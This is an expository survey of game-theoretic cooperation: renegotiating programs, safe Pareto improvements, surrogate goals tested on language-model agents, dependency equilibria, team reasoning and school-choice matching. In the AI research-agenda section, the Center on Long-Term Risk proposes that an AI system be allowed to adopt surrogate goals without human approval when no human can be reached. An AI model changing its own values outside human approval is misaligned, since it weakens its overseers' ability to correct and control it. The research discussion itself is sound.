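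A player who accepts more outcomes is more likely to reach an agreement, but may get a worse one. DiGiovanni and colleagues identify additional outcomes that a player can accept without this risk. They start with each player's lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. In Chicken this is 1, the payoff from swerving while the other driver dares. Driver 1 can also accept every outcome, including lotteries, that gives driver 2 exactly 1 and driver 1 at least 1. None of these is better for driver 2 than giving in completely, so they shouldn't make driver 2 any less willing to give in.

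| | Driver 1 accepts | Driver 2 accepts | Result after a clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither adds a fallback | (5, 1) | (1, 5) | −9, −9 |
| Both add a fallback | (x, 1) for x from 1 to 5 | (1, y) for y from 1 to 5 | 1, 1 |
| Driver 2 also accepts (5, 1) | (x, 1) for x from 1 to 5 | (1, y) for y from 1 to 5, and (5, 1) | 5, 1 |

The second row shows the guarantee, and the third shows that driver 1 can still get 5 if driver 2 is willing to give in. If driver 1 had also accepted (3,3) and driver 2 accepted both (3,3) and (5,1), the selection rule might have chosen (3,3), leaving driver 1 with 3 points instead of 5.

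The guaranteed payoff of 1 is an average, which the drivers can produce from the outcomes in the table only by using a lottery in which both swerve five times in six and crash one time in six. If each driver could destroy 2 points of their own payoff, as in a losing contract, both could swerve and get exactly 1 every time. DiGiovanni and colleagues' own example needs no lottery. Two AI assistants choose among three times for a meeting, which happens only if both choose the same time. The first time is worth (3,1), the second (1,3) and the third (1,1). If each assistant insists on its own side's favourite, they fall back on the third time.

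A program must also be able to adjust the set of outcomes it accepts to the program it faces. Suppose driver 2 accepts only (2, 0.5) and (1, 1), while driver 1 accepts (5, 1) and (2, 0.5). They agree on (2, 0.5), the only outcome both accept. If driver 1 also accepted (1, 1) against every program, the selection rule might choose that instead, and driver 1 would get 1 rather than 2. Against this program, driver 1 should add only outcomes that give it at least 2.

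The theorem says that every player gets at least their lowest efficient payoff, and it needs more assumptions than the previous one:

- Programs that don't renegotiate respond to a renegotiation program as they would to its default.
- If a player adds the fallback outcomes, the others leave their own sets alone or add outcomes from the same group.
- If the overlap gains outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as the one the selection rule would have picked, the new choice is also at least as good for everyone.
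- Players can use lotteries, and they accept additional outcomes when doing so doesn't change their expected payoff.

A player never loses by adding the fallback, whatever program they submit and whatever program they face. Adding it either leaves the overlap and the result unchanged, or adds outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as the previous result. Once all the players have added their fallbacks, the sets share an outcome that gives each player the larger of their previous payoff and their lowest efficient payoff. The selection rule then can't choose an outcome that gives any player less than their lowest efficient payoff.

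This guarantee is useful only if a clash is worse than giving in. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a suspect's lowest payoff in any efficient outcome is 1, from cooperating while the other defects, but mutual defection already gives both 6. In the full Demand Game, invading an unarmed neighbour is also an efficient outcome, so the theorem guarantees each country only −5, worse than the −3 from war. If the countries counted only outcomes without an invasion, the guarantee would be 0.

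### Why renegotiation guarantees no more than this

Both drivers would prefer (3,3) to (1,1), so they might try to renegotiate again. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider programs that renegotiate for any fixed number of rounds, using the result of each round as the default for the next. They prove that in bargaining games, where no two players can both get their best payoff, the total gain above the guarantee can be arbitrarily small even if every round makes both players strictly better off.

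The proof constructs beliefs that lead each player to concede very little. Suppose there are ten rounds, and driver 1 expects driver 2 to give way gradually. Driver 1 thinks that by the last round driver 2 will accept an outcome worth 4.9 to driver 1, but probably nothing better for driver 1. The efficient outcome worth 4.9 to driver 1 is worth 1.1 to driver 2. Driver 1 therefore plans to let driver 2's payoff rise by only 0.01 a round, from 1 to 1.1. If driver 2 reasons the same way, they end up with 1.1 each.

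The assumptions allow players to do this badly, but don't imply that they will. With more optimistic expectations of fairness, for example, both drivers might accept (3,3) at once.

The outcome (1,1) can result from a Nash equilibrium. If driver 2's default is "always dare" and driver 2 accepts only outcomes that give driver 1 exactly 1, then driver 1 can't get more than 1 with any program. The same is true with the roles reversed, so neither driver can gain by changing programs alone. The equilibrium isn't a strong one, because both drivers would gain by rewriting their programs together.

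The theorem also doesn't protect a player against a group. If three countries claim a desert that any two of them can seize, two can submit default programs that seize it together. The third country then gets 0, its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. Because the outcome is already efficient, the programs have nothing to renegotiate.

### An offer that invites harder bargaining

The second assumption in the theorem is doubtful. Suppose driver 2 would have accepted (5,1) to avoid a crash. Once driver 1 offers the fallback to every renegotiation program, driver 2 can refuse (5,1) and insist on (1,5). If driver 1 doesn't agree, driver 2 still gets 1, the same as from accepting (5,1). Driver 2's refusal reduces driver 1's payoff from 5 to 1.

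The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and colleagues did this work, now acknowledges that the algorithm needs reworking for this reason. The proposed repair is to offer the fallback only to players who don't bargain harder because of it. If driver 2 would accept (5,1) without the fallback but refuses it with the fallback, driver 1's program would withdraw the fallback and the cars would crash. The Center thinks this repair looks straightforward but hasn't yet formally confirmed that it works.

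Even then, driver 1 has to know what driver 2's program would have done in other circumstances. Driver 1 may learn this by reading the code, but people and organizations rarely offer such clear evidence about themselves. Players might also rely on crude information, such as whether a counterpart uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and make larger demands of anyone who does. The Center lists this possibility as an unresolved objection to the assumptions about punishment.

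### Cheaper clashes can make players bolder

The most serious objection to renegotiation is that it may change the default programs. Each theorem is about whether a player should add renegotiation to a given program, with that player's beliefs about the others held fixed. But players who expect to renegotiate may choose more aggressive defaults, which makes the baseline worse.

In ordinary Chicken, a driver should dare only if the chance that the other driver dares is less than one in six. If both drivers know that renegotiation will turn any crash into (1,1), daring gives a driver 5 when the other swerves and 1 when the other dares, while swerving gives 3 and 1. Daring is then never worse than swerving, and it is better whenever the other driver might swerve. If both dare, each gets 1, compared with about 2.67 in the equilibrium without renegotiation where both choose at random. Renegotiation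 leaves neither driver worse off for any given pair of default programs, but making it available leaves both worse off than in that equilibrium because it changes which defaults they choose.

A more generous improvement makes daring even more attractive. If a crash becomes (3,3), both drivers dare and get 3, but a driver who would have got 5 by default loses 2. Daring by default is also dangerous against anyone who doesn't renegotiate, because a crash with them would actually happen.

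The Center on Long-Term Risk is considering two conditions that might prevent this. The weaker is "participation independence", meaning a player's demands are the same whether or not the counterpart takes part in the improvement. Renegotiation programs meet this condition by construction if players submit them independently, because the default part doesn't change when the other player opts out. A driver who refuses to renegotiate therefore faces the same "always dare" as one who agrees. This gives the driver a reason to take part but doesn't stop anyone from choosing "always dare" in the first place.

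The stronger condition, "foreknowledge independence", requires a player to make the same demands as if the player had known beforehand that the counterpart wouldn't take part. In Chicken, this would keep the drivers at their original one-in-six chance of daring. Renegotiation would then help only when both dare, which has a one-in-36 chance, and would raise each driver's expected payoff from about 2.67 to 2.94.

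The Center hasn't settled whether players need the stronger condition. Under that condition, a player who adopts an improvement doesn't become more aggressive towards those who refuse it, but the condition is hard to meet in practice. A firm that knows clashes do little damage can choose a tougher negotiator without telling anyone why. It may also do so unintentionally, since keeping the negotiators who get the best results would favour tougher ones.

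One possible solution is for the agent to adopt the surrogate goal before it sets its demands. It then treats threats against that goal as real threats, so a clash seems as bad to it as ever and it has no reason to be reckless. Someone who sets the demands first, knowing that the agent will later adopt a harmless surrogate goal, has less to fear from a clash. This favors delegating the whole decision to the agent, including how much to demand, though the argument works best in a single isolated dispute. An owner who makes other decisions in the meantime, such as how to train the agent, can still be influenced by knowing that clashes will do little harm.

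### A research agenda for AI systems

The Center is interested in these mechanisms because powerful AI systems may be able to make binding commitments. Such commitments could help them cooperate, as McAfee's program does, but could also lock them into a conflict. In the Center's example, two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before discovering that the demands are incompatible. They could instead promise to back down if the demands clash, but a counterpart who saw such a promise could safely demand more.

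Another of the Center's examples applies renegotiation to a dispute between two agents over the values of an AI system they will build. One demands a 50% share for its own values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. In the renegotiated version, both keep their demands, but if they fail to agree, they each try to take control without using the device, which makes the conflict less destructive.

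The Center expects advanced AI systems to use safe improvements by default, but worries that early decisions could prevent this. For example, a developer might sensibly guard against misaligned AI by forbidding a system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach a human.

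The 2026 agenda has three parts. The first is to test whether current models support commitments that would rule out safe improvements, overlook such improvements when they are clearly useful, or reason badly about them. The second is to study when agents would each choose to take part, and to persuade AI companies to keep that option available. The third is to find out which parts of this research AI systems can do reliably. The Center's researchers have found that current models mostly reason poorly about the concepts but are useful for some tasks. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a workflow for the first part and what should count as a clear failure.

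### Teaching language models a surrogate goal

The most detailed experiment so far concerns surrogate goals, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2016. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models respond to a harmless threat as they would to a harmful one. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to pay to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. If the owner's agent is equally likely to give in to either threat, the company loses nothing by making the second one, and the owner is unharmed if the company carries it out.

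The researchers wrote 101 such scenarios with the help of GPT-4 and compared four methods:

- A prompt explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trains the model on examples in which it responds to both kinds of threat alike.
- A three-step procedure asks the model whether a message contains a surrogate threat, has it rewrite any such threat as the corresponding ordinary one, and then asks for a response to the rewritten message.
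- The last method is the same procedure with a model specially trained to do the rewriting.

The procedure's three steps take place in separate conversations, so the model that decides whether to give in doesn't know that the original threat was harmless. If the first two steps work perfectly, it will respond exactly as it would to an ordinary threat. In a single conversation, the model might hold out because it knew that nobody would get hurt.

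For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 responses and estimated the difference between the chance of giving in to the surrogate threat and the original chance of giving in to the ordinary threat. Fine-tuning and a three-step procedure did about equally well, and both were much more accurate than the simple prompt.

Oesterheld and colleagues also looked for side effects. An agent that cares about burning money might waste effort preventing it when nobody has made a threat, so they tested the models on 1,216 other scenarios in which money might burn. They also used irrelevant threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, and standard tests of ability and truthfulness. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects, because it changes the model's behaviour only when it detects a surrogate threat. The prompt and fine-tuning had strong unwanted effects in some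 tests.

The models' original behaviour was not a very natural baseline. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to write more elaborate instructions before comparing methods. They did all their fine-tuning on GPT-3.5 in April 2024, so newer models may need less help.

The experiment shows that a model can treat two threats alike, which is necessary for a surrogate goal to work. It doesn't show that both sides end up better off, because the scenarios fix the demand and the threat in advance. A real company could choose which threat to make, and might demand more or threaten more often once it knew how the owner's agent would respond.

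## Cooperation without enforcement in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Contracts, mediators and programs that read each other all change what a suspect can get by defecting. Several philosophers and economists argue that the suspects could cooperate without any of these in the original one-shot game. On their theories, mutual cooperation is stable because of how the suspects reason, not because anyone enforces an agreement or punishes a defector. The baseline is still mutual defection, which gives each suspect 6, and a suspect who cooperates while the other defects still gets only 1.

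### What one suspect's choice indicates about the other's

To test for a Nash equilibrium, a player considers changing their own action while everyone else's stays fixed. In *Dependency Equilibria*, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (2007) proposes a different test, in which each player judges an action by what the others would probably do given that action. If two suspects think alike, one who decides to defect has reason to expect the other to defect too.

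Let p be a probability distribution over pairs of actions, which describes what both players believe, and let p(b|a) be the probability that Player 2 does b given that Player 1 does a. Player 1's expected payoff from a is then

V₁(a) = Σ_b p(b|a) u₁(a,b),

and Player 2's is defined in the same way. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every action that a player might take has the highest expected payoff, in this sense, of all that player's actions.

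If both suspects are certain to cooperate, the probability of anything "given that Player 1 defects" is undefined, because Player 1 never does. Spohn therefore starts from beliefs that allow every pair of actions some small probability and lets the unwanted ones shrink to nothing. These beliefs are close to certain cooperation:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 98.98% | 0.01% |
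| Player 1 defects | 0.01% | 1% |

If Player 1 cooperates, Player 2 almost certainly does too, and Player 1 expects nearly 10. If Player 1 defects, there is a 99% chance that Player 2 does too, and Player 1 expects about 6.05. As the 1% shrinks towards zero and the two 0.01% entries shrink faster, the expected payoffs approach 10 for cooperating and 6 for defecting. The same holds for Player 2, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

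A player who applied the Nash test to the same table would put the chance that Player 2 cooperates at 98.99%, whatever Player 1 does, and would expect 10.95 from defecting and 9.91 from cooperating. A shared random signal, as used in correlated equilibrium, doesn't help either. It links the players' actions, but a player deciding whether to ignore it still treats the others' actions as fixed.

The suspects' choices don't have to be this closely linked. Suppose the first suspect thinks the second will cooperate with probability c if the first cooperates and d if the first defects. The first suspect's expected payoff is 1 + 9c from cooperating and 6 + 5d from defecting, so cooperating is at least as good if 9c ≥ 5 + 5d. If c is 90%, d can be as high as 62%. If c and d are equal, defecting is always better. In general, if players believe their choices are independent, the only dependency equilibria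 are Nash equilibria.

### Any outcome that satisfies the constraint qualifies

This argument does not depend on the particular payoffs. Spohn proves that, in a two-player game, any pair of actions that gives both players at least as much as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. So if the baseline is a Nash equilibrium, every pair of actions that satisfies the Pareto constraint is a dependency equilibrium.

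Call the Nash equilibrium σ and the better outcome s*. Suppose everyone is nearly certain of s*, but thinks there is a small chance that they will all play σ instead. If player i takes some action a′ that doesn't belong to s*, this indicates that the small chance has come about, so the others are playing their parts of σ. (If σ never includes a′, add a still smaller chance that player i takes a′ while the others play σ.) Then

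u_i(a′, σ_{−i}) ≤ u_i(σ) ≤ u_i(s*).

The first inequality defines a Nash equilibrium, and the second is the Pareto constraint. The belief that any deviation returns everyone to the baseline sustains cooperation, as threats do in a repeated game, except that nobody has to carry out a threat.

*Dependency Equilibria*, by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, extends the theorem to any number of players. It also shows that the better outcome need only match some dependency equilibrium, which may be worse than every Nash equilibrium. The paper further proves that no player's expected payoff in a dependency equilibrium can fall below their security level, the most they can guarantee with a single action whatever the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the security level is 6, the same as the baseline, so every dependency equilibrium satisfies the Pareto constraint on average. Mutual defection is one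 such equilibrium. In another, each suspect cooperates half the time, their choices match five times in seven, and each expects a payoff of about 7.4.

In other games, a dependency equilibrium can be much worse than the baseline. In Hi-Lo, two players get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. Suppose each player is convinced that the other will do the opposite of whatever they do. Both actions then yield nothing, so neither is better, and always choosing differently is a dependency equilibrium. Spohn and colleagues also apply the concept to the Ultimatum Game, where it allows a fair division but also every other division, so it can't predict which one people will choose.

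Rong and Halpern (2014) use a stricter test in *Cooperative Equilibrium*. An outcome of a two-player game passes if each player gets at least the most they could get when the other player makes a best reply to their strategy. Mutual cooperation passes because a suspect whose partner makes a best reply always faces defection and gets at most 6. Any outcome that is at least as good for both players as a passing one also passes. A passing outcome gives each player at least as much as every Nash equilibrium does, so the test eliminates the bad outcomes in Hi-Lo. However, some games have no passing outcome. If two people each claim part of a dollar and get nothing when their claims add up to more than a dollar, every division of the dollar is a Nash equilibrium, so a passing outcome would have to give each person the whole dollar, which is impossible.

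### Players who don't know each other's aims

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies an extreme case in which the players, unlike the two suspects, don't know whom they are dealing with. A very large universe may contain many civilizations that can never communicate but whose members reason alike and care about what happens elsewhere. If each civilization used some of its resources to further the others' aims, all of them might be better off. None can check what the others do, so any cooperation has to come from the kind of reasoning Spohn describes.

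In Treutlein's model, each player has a type, which fixes its values and what it is able to do. Players know their own type and have beliefs about the others'. Suppose there are n players, each player's actions add separately to everyone's payoffs, and every player of type t′ takes the action a_{t′}. A player of type t then expects

u_{t,t}(a_t) + (n − 1) Σ_{t′} p(t′|t) u_{t′,t}(a_{t′}),

where u_{t′,t} is what a player of type t′ provides to one of type t, and p(t′|t) is the probability, in the eyes of a type-t player, that any given other player has type t′. The first term is what the player provides for itself and the second is what it expects from everyone else. In a large group the second term dominates.

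In one example, there are two types of player, and any other player is equally likely to be either type. Each player can share its effort or serve only its own type's aims.

| | Provides to each player of its own type, itself included | Provides to each player of the other type |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 2 | 2 |
| Serves its own aims | 3 | 0 |

If the two players knew that their types differed, this would be a Prisoner's Dilemma, with 4 each if both share and 3 each if neither does. But if their types are the same, sharing gives them 4 each and not sharing gives them 6. Since they don't know which case they are in, each expects 4 if both share and 4.5 if neither does. Sharing therefore violates the Pareto constraint on average, and it isn't a dependency equilibrium even if each player is sure that the other will make the same choice.

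With ten players, each expects 20 if all share and 16.5 if none do, and universal sharing is a dependency equilibrium. A player who shares provides 1 less for itself but expects an extra 0.5 from each of the others if they share too. It breaks even if two others share and gains 3.5 overall if all nine do. (Treutlein's figures, 22 and 18, are for ten players plus the one doing the calculation.)

Treutlein extends Spohn's theorem to games of this kind. Any plan that gives every type at least what it expects in a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium, including plans that involve lotteries or continuous amounts of effort. Treutlein admits that the concept therefore does little to narrow down what players should expect of each other. They need some other way to settle on the same plan without communicating. Treutlein suggests the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximizes the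 product of the players' gains over the baseline. It is precisely defined, so distant players might each arrive at it. The model assumes that everyone starts from the same probabilities about types, which Treutlein calls unrealistic.

### Groups that split off

Some players may prefer to cooperate only with one another. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players get payoffs of (5, 5, 15) if each serves its own aims. Player 3 benefits from what Players 1 and 2 do for themselves. A plan for all three gives (6, 6, 17), which is better for everyone and therefore a dependency equilibrium. But Players 1 and 2 can pursue an aim that only they share, which gives (8, 8, 5).

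No plan gives Players 1 and 2 at least 8 each and Player 3 at least 15, so under every agreement that respects the baseline, either Players 1 and 2 together or Player 3 alone can gain by deviating. This means the core is empty if players outside a coalition go back to serving their own aims. Requiring a dependency equilibrium doesn't resolve this, because (8, 8, 5) is also one as long as Players 1 and 2 each believe that if they stopped cooperating, the other would too.

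Treutlein takes this as a strong argument against using the Nash equilibrium as the baseline, since Player 3's payoff there depends on the other two not cooperating. The proposed alternative baseline is what a player can get alone if the others may form any groups they like and each group acts efficiently for its members. This keeps the Pareto-improvement constraint but protects bystanders much less, since Player 3's baseline falls from 15 to 5. Treutlein proves that if players' contributions add up separately, as here, some agreement exists that no group can improve on when outsiders respond by forming such groups.

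### Constrained maximization

In *Morals by agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier bases an earlier theory on people's dispositions instead of their beliefs. He asks how it can be rational to accept moral limits on pursuing one's own interest, and begins his answer with situations like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Gauthier contrasts two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always picks the action with the highest payoff given what the others are doing. A constrained maximizer, if confident enough that the others will do their parts, carries out a joint plan that the players would have agreed on if they could have bargained rationally and made binding contracts. Towards anyone else, a constrained maximizer acts like a straightforward one. Constrained maximization resembles McAfee's program, which cooperates only with copies of itself, but people can't check each other's dispositions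 by reading code.

Constrained maximizers therefore need some ability to recognize one another. Sugden points out in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* that Gauthier shows only that the disposition benefits those who have it if enough people share it and if people are "translucent" enough for others to judge their dispositions fairly accurately.

Both conditions are easy to see with the suspects' payoffs. Suppose people meet at random and a share q of them are constrained maximizers. Two constrained maximizers recognize each other with probability r and then cooperate; otherwise both defect. With probability m, a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward one for a cooperator and gets 1 while the other gets 11. The expected payoffs are

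constrained: 6 + 4qr − 5(1 − q)m

straightforward: 6 + 5qm.

The constrained disposition yields a higher average payoff if 4qr > 5m. If r is 80% and m is 10%, at least 16% of people must share the disposition for this to hold. If m rises to 30%, about 47% must. If people can't tell the two dispositions apart at all, r and m are equal and the condition is never met. When it is met, people with the constrained disposition also average more than the baseline of 6, and their advantage grows as more people adopt it.

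Gauthier also excludes baselines that one party reached by making another worse off than they would have been without any dealings between them. He illustrates this with masters who offer to free their slaves if the slaves will go on serving them willingly. Both sides would be better off without the coercion, so the deal is a Pareto improvement on slavery. But once free, the former slaves would have no reason to keep a bargain whose terms resulted from coercion.

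An example from Treutlein shows how much a threat can change an agreement. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, each player gets 3. Player 2 could instead take an action that lowers Player 1's payoff to −3 and Player 2's own to 2. The Nash bargaining solution is (4,4) if they bargain from (3,3). If they bargain from the threatened outcome, the solution is a lottery between (4,4) and (2,5) that gives them 2.5 and 4.75 on average. Player 1 is then worse off than with no bargain, even though the agreement satisfies a Pareto constraint that uses the threatened outcome as its baseline. As with renegotiating programs, players who know that the default affects the final outcome have a reason to make the default worse.

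Treutlein proves that the second agreement is also a dependency equilibrium, because Player 1 may believe that Player 2 would carry out the threat if refused. So something like Gauthier's proviso has to come from outside the equilibrium concept. Treutlein thinks rational agents should refuse to treat such a threat as the baseline, but leaves open what the right baseline is.

### Asking what "we" should do

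Players can have trouble coordinating even when none of them gains by defecting. Sugden describes two footballers on the same team. One has the ball and must pass left or right, while the other must run left or right to meet the pass, and they have no time to talk. They have a 10% chance of scoring if both choose left, an 11% chance if both choose right, and no chance otherwise. This is a version of Hi-Lo, and both should obviously choose right.

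The usual theory can't explain why both players should go right. Each player does best by going the same way as the other, so both going right and both going left are Nash equilibria. Sugden imagines a coach who tells both players to go right because this gives the team its best chance. One player objects that going right is best only if the other also goes right, and that the coach hasn't given the other player a reason to do so either. The coach is answering the question "What should we do?", while the player is asking what to do given a prediction about the other player.

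In team reasoning, the players work out which combination of actions is best for them as a group, and then each does their part. Sugden traces the idea to David Hodgson's work on utilitarianism in 1967, and Michael Bacharach and Sugden later developed it into a theory of games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects who reason this way compare mutual cooperation (10,10), mutual defection (6,6) and the two outcomes where only one cooperates. Mutual cooperation gives the highest total, 20, so both cooperate.

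Whether a team respects the Pareto constraint depends on its goal. A team that maximizes its total payoff would choose (9,1) over (3,3), even if the baseline is (2,2). In *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit*, Sugden (2014) proposes a version of team reasoning in which members pursue their common interests instead of maximizing a single team payoff. The players have no common interest in (9,1), because it leaves one of them worse off than the baseline.

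Sugden reads Gauthier as a team reasoner of this second kind. A constrained maximizer also chooses an action as part of a joint plan, and would have no reason to choose it in isolation. Hodgson's players select the plan that maximizes one collective objective, whereas Gauthier's select the plan they would have agreed on if each had bargained for their own objective. Gauthier resisted the comparison and argued that individual reasoning, together with a principle that favours the best equilibrium, is enough for games like Hi-Lo. Sugden replies that such a principle is about how players should act together, so it already belongs to team reasoning.

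The theory also needs a rule for who belongs to the team. If two of the three pirates reason as a team of two, they should defect together at the third's expense, which is the kind of deviation that strong Nash equilibrium rules out. A team of three does better only by the standards of someone who already counts the third pirate as a member.

### The gain from defecting

All these theories face the same objection. When a suspect decides, the other has either cooperated or not, and nothing the suspect does will change that. Defecting gives the suspect a better outcome in both cases, and no penalty, mediator or program removes that advantage.

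Spohn answers that the comparison uses the wrong probabilities because it assumes that one suspect's choice indicates nothing about the other's. Critics call it magical thinking to suppose otherwise, and Spohn concedes that dependency equilibria look like "causal nonsense" at first. But two events can be correlated without either causing the other if they share a cause. Spohn and colleagues point out that two criminals with a long career behind them have had plenty of time to shape each other's outlook before the police separate them. They also suggest that players could form linked beliefs by recording which actions occur together instead of keeping a separate record for each player. This process may never settle, but if it does, it settles on a dependency equilibrium.

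A shared cause shows that the suspects' beliefs could be correct, but not that they should act on them. A falling barometer and a storm share a cause, but pushing the needle up won't prevent the storm. Causal decision theory, which judges an action by its effects, recommends defecting for a similar reason, because a suspect's choice can't change the past that the two share. Evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it indicates, recommends cooperating. Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situation*, tries to justify cooperation while still reasoning causally, arguing that agents should include their own decision-making in their picture of what causes what. A suspect's state of mind then causes the choice, and the two suspects' states of mind may have developed together.

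Even so, Spohn allows that the suspects are free to break this connection, in which case they defect. Under his theory, cooperation can be rational, but the theory gives a suspect no reason not to break the connection. The case for cooperation is much stronger for two copies of the same computer program, which will choose alike if they get the same input. Treutlein considers it an open question how strong the connection is for human beings.

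Rong and Halpern reason that if one suspect defects, the other may later start making best replies too, and both will end up with 6. They grant that a game played once has no later rounds, and they describe this kind of cooperation as more "fragile" than a Nash equilibrium.

Gauthier accepts that a player can gain from a single defection, but replies that people willing to defect seldom get the chance, because others recognize them and refuse to cooperate. Seeming constrained and then defecting would be best, but people can't reliably manage this if they are translucent, meaning that others can partly detect their dispositions. The argument therefore depends on how translucent people are, and Sugden notes that Gauthier offers only informal speculation about this. The argument also justifies being disposed to cooperate more clearly than it justifies cooperating when defection would go unpunished.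 In *Achieving Pareto-Optimality*, Gauthier (2013) goes further and rejects the standard behind this objection. He argues that rational players should carry out an agreed, Pareto-efficient outcome instead of seeking their best replies to one another.

In reply, Sugden defines payoffs by what a player would choose when no other player is involved. Some game theorists instead define them by what a player would choose in the game itself, so a suspect who cooperates must have had different payoffs. Under Sugden's definition, a suspect can prefer 11 to 10 and still cooperate. This makes it possible to discuss rational cooperation, but it doesn't show that a suspect ought to ask what "we" should do. Spohn and colleagues raise this objection to both Gauthier's account and team reasoning, since neither makes clear when to switch from one way of reasoning to the other.

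It is hard to tell from people's choices whether they reason cooperatively. Rong and Halpern cite a survey in which 51 members of the Game Theory Society chose a claim for the Traveler's Dilemma, where two people each ask for between $2 and $100 and the person who asks for less earns a small bonus at the other's expense. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to ask for $2, but only three members did, while 37 asked for $90 or more. These high claims aren't good evidence of cooperative reasoning, because the most successful claim was $97, so a purely self-interested person who expected the others to ask for a lot would have done the same.

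The Prisoner's Dilemma is a cleaner test, since defecting is the best reply whatever a player expects the other to do. In the games Charness and colleagues studied, players cooperated at most 18% of the time without promises of payment. If the other suspect had an 18% chance of cooperating regardless of what the first did, the first suspect's expected payoff would be about 2.6 from cooperating and 6.9 from defecting. A player who relies on any of these theories to cooperate, and is wrong about the other player, ends up well below the baseline.

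## School places: improving on a stable assignment

People need to trust each other less when a central authority carries out the joint action for them. Many cities assign school places this way. Each family's only choice is what ranking of schools to submit, and the authority uses a published procedure to turn the rankings into an assignment.

The standard procedure, deferred acceptance, can leave two students each holding the place the other wants. Its assignment is the baseline here, and an improvement must give every student a school they like at least as much as their baseline school.

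### How deferred acceptance works

David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published the procedure in 1962. Suppose three students compete for three schools with one seat each. Each school has a priority order over the students, which might depend on siblings, distance or grades.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1's ranking | B | A | C |
| Student 2's ranking | A | B | C |
| Student 3's ranking | A | B | C |
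| School A's priorities | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| School B's priorities | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| School C's priorities | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Each student first applies to their favourite school. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, where they may displace somebody. The procedure ends when no school rejects anyone.

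| Round | Applications | Rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to B, 2 and 3 to A | A rejects 2 |
| 2 | 2 to B | B rejects 1 |
| 3 | 1 to A | A rejects 3 |
| 4 | 3 to B | B rejects 3 |
| 5 | 3 to C | None |

Student 1 gets A, student 2 gets B and student 3 gets C. This assignment is stable because no school that a student prefers to their own has an empty seat or has admitted someone with lower priority. Families therefore have no grounds for appeal. Stability also matters when schools choose their own students, because a student and a school that prefer each other to what they got may make a private deal. In *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences* (2009), Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth describe how some New York high schools used to hide places so that they could fill them later with students they preferred. The three economists helped the city switch to deferred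 acceptance in 2003–04.

Deferred acceptance also gives every student a school they like at least as much as the one they would get in any other stable assignment. It is strategy-proof for students, which means no student can get a better school by submitting a false ranking, whatever the others submit.

But students 1 and 2 would each get their first choice by swapping, and student 3 would still have C. The swap is a Pareto improvement for the students, but it overrides student 3's priority at A by giving the seat to student 2, who ranks lower there. Student 3 loses nothing, since deferred acceptance doesn't give student 3 that seat either.

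### Asking for consent

In *School Choice with Consent*, Kesten (2010) proposes asking students to waive priorities that have no effect on their own assignment. The resulting mechanism is called efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance.

In round 1 of the example, A provisionally accepts student 3 and rejects student 2. Student 2 then displaces student 1 from B, and student 1 displaces student 3 from A. Student 3 gains nothing by applying to A, but the application keeps the other two from getting their first choices. A student is called an interrupter at a school if, like student 3 at A, they are provisionally accepted, someone else is rejected while they hold the place, and they are later rejected too.

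Nobody knows beforehand who the interrupters will be, so the authority asks all students for consent when they submit their rankings. It then takes these steps:

1. It runs deferred acceptance.
2. It finds the last round in which a school rejects a consenting interrupter, and deletes that school from the interrupter's ranking.
3. It runs deferred acceptance again with the shortened ranking, and repeats the process until it finds no more consenting interrupters.

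If student 3 consents, the authority deletes A from student 3's ranking. Student 2 then gets A and student 1 gets B. Student 3 applies to B, which prefers student 1, and ends up at C as before. If student 3 refuses, the original assignment stands. In general, every student does at least as well as under deferred acceptance, and the result is Pareto-efficient for students if everyone consents.

*Consistent Pareto improvement over the student-optimal stable mechanism* (Doğan and Yenmez, 2019) uses a simpler version for when everyone consents. After running deferred acceptance, the authority looks for schools that no student prefers to their assigned school. It makes those schools' assignments final, removes the schools and their students, and runs the procedure again for everyone else. Here C is such a school, so student 3 keeps the seat there, and the second run gives students 1 and 2 their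 first choices.

If student 3 had not consented, they could complain that A admitted someone with lower priority. Tang and Zhang, in *Weak stability and Pareto efficiency in school choice* (2020), give a reason to take such complaints less seriously. Suppose the authority gave A to student 3. Student 2 would then claim B, where student 2 has the highest priority. Student 1 would lose B and claim A, and student 3 would be back at C. Tang and Zhang call an assignment weakly stable if no claim of this kind can succeed without creating a new one, and they prove that the efficiency-adjusted mechanism always produces such an assignment.

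### The same outcome as an equilibrium

The students could also reach the improved assignment under ordinary deferred acceptance by submitting different rankings. Honest rankings are a strong Nash equilibrium of deferred acceptance, because no group of students can change their rankings so that all of them get better schools. But they aren't always a strictly strong equilibrium, which also requires that no group can change its rankings so that some members gain and none lose. In the example, if student 3 left A off the list, student 1 would get B and student 3 would still get C.

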